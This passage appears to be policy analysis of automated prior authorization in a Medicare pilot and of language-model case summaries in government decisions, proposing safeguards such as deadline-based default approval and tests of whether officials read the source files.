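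The early results are mixed. Two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. In Texas, officials estimated that about 62 per cent of requests succeeded on the first try. These numbers are not error rates, because a refusal may be correct or may only mean that a document was missing.

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country. They found that use of the steroid injections fell by 15.0 per cent in the first six months, and use of the other covered treatments by 19.5 per cent, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). The programme has reduced treatment, but Neprash says they can't yet tell whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary.

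None of these figures shows whether the clinicians' review works. To assess that, CMS would have to publish how long clinicians spend on each request, how often they approve a request that the software did not, and how many of their refusals turn out to be wrong. Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, announced the release of over 800 more pages of records in October, so some of this information may still become public.

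The programme has also shown that one-sided approval does not protect patients from delays. CMS expects contractors to answer within 72 hours, but one request went unanswered for 83 days. Nobody had refused it, so the rule about clinicians did not apply, but the patient still had no approval. An agency could fix this by treating a request as approved once the deadline has passed. Before the launch, Innovaccer, the contractor in Ohio, told CMS of a similar plan to approve every request automatically until its software was ready. Automatic approval could waste some of Medicare's money, but it would not leave patients in pain while engineers fixed the software.

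### When software summarises the file

Language models can now summarise a file or draft the decision, so an official may end up reviewing the model's account of a case instead of the original documents. Suppose a claimant missed an appointment because she was in hospital, and explained this on the fourth page of a letter. The model leaves this out of its summary and then drafts a refusal because she "gave no reason". An official who checks the draft only against the summary will miss the error, because both omit her explanation.

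The UK Home Office tested a tool that summarised asylum interviews. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) found that the tool saved an average of 23 minutes per case, but that 9 per cent of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. The Home Office removed those summaries from the pilot. In ordinary use, officials would have to find the faulty summaries themselves by reading the transcripts, which would use up much of the time saved.

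References let an official click on a claim and check whether the transcript supports it. This exposes statements that the software invented or distorted, but someone has to read the original to find facts that it left out. An agency could require officials to read at least the claimant's own words before opening the summary, and to write down their main reason before opening a draft decision. Using different models for the summary and the draft decision would reduce the chance that both contain the same mistake, although two models can easily miss the same sentence.

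Before relying on a tool that summarizes case files, an agency can test whether officials still read the files themselves. It could take 200 old files, remove one decisive fact from half of the summaries, and randomly assign officials to receive either the summary alone or the summary with the full file. If officials with the full file miss the fact about as often as the others, they probably aren't reading the file.
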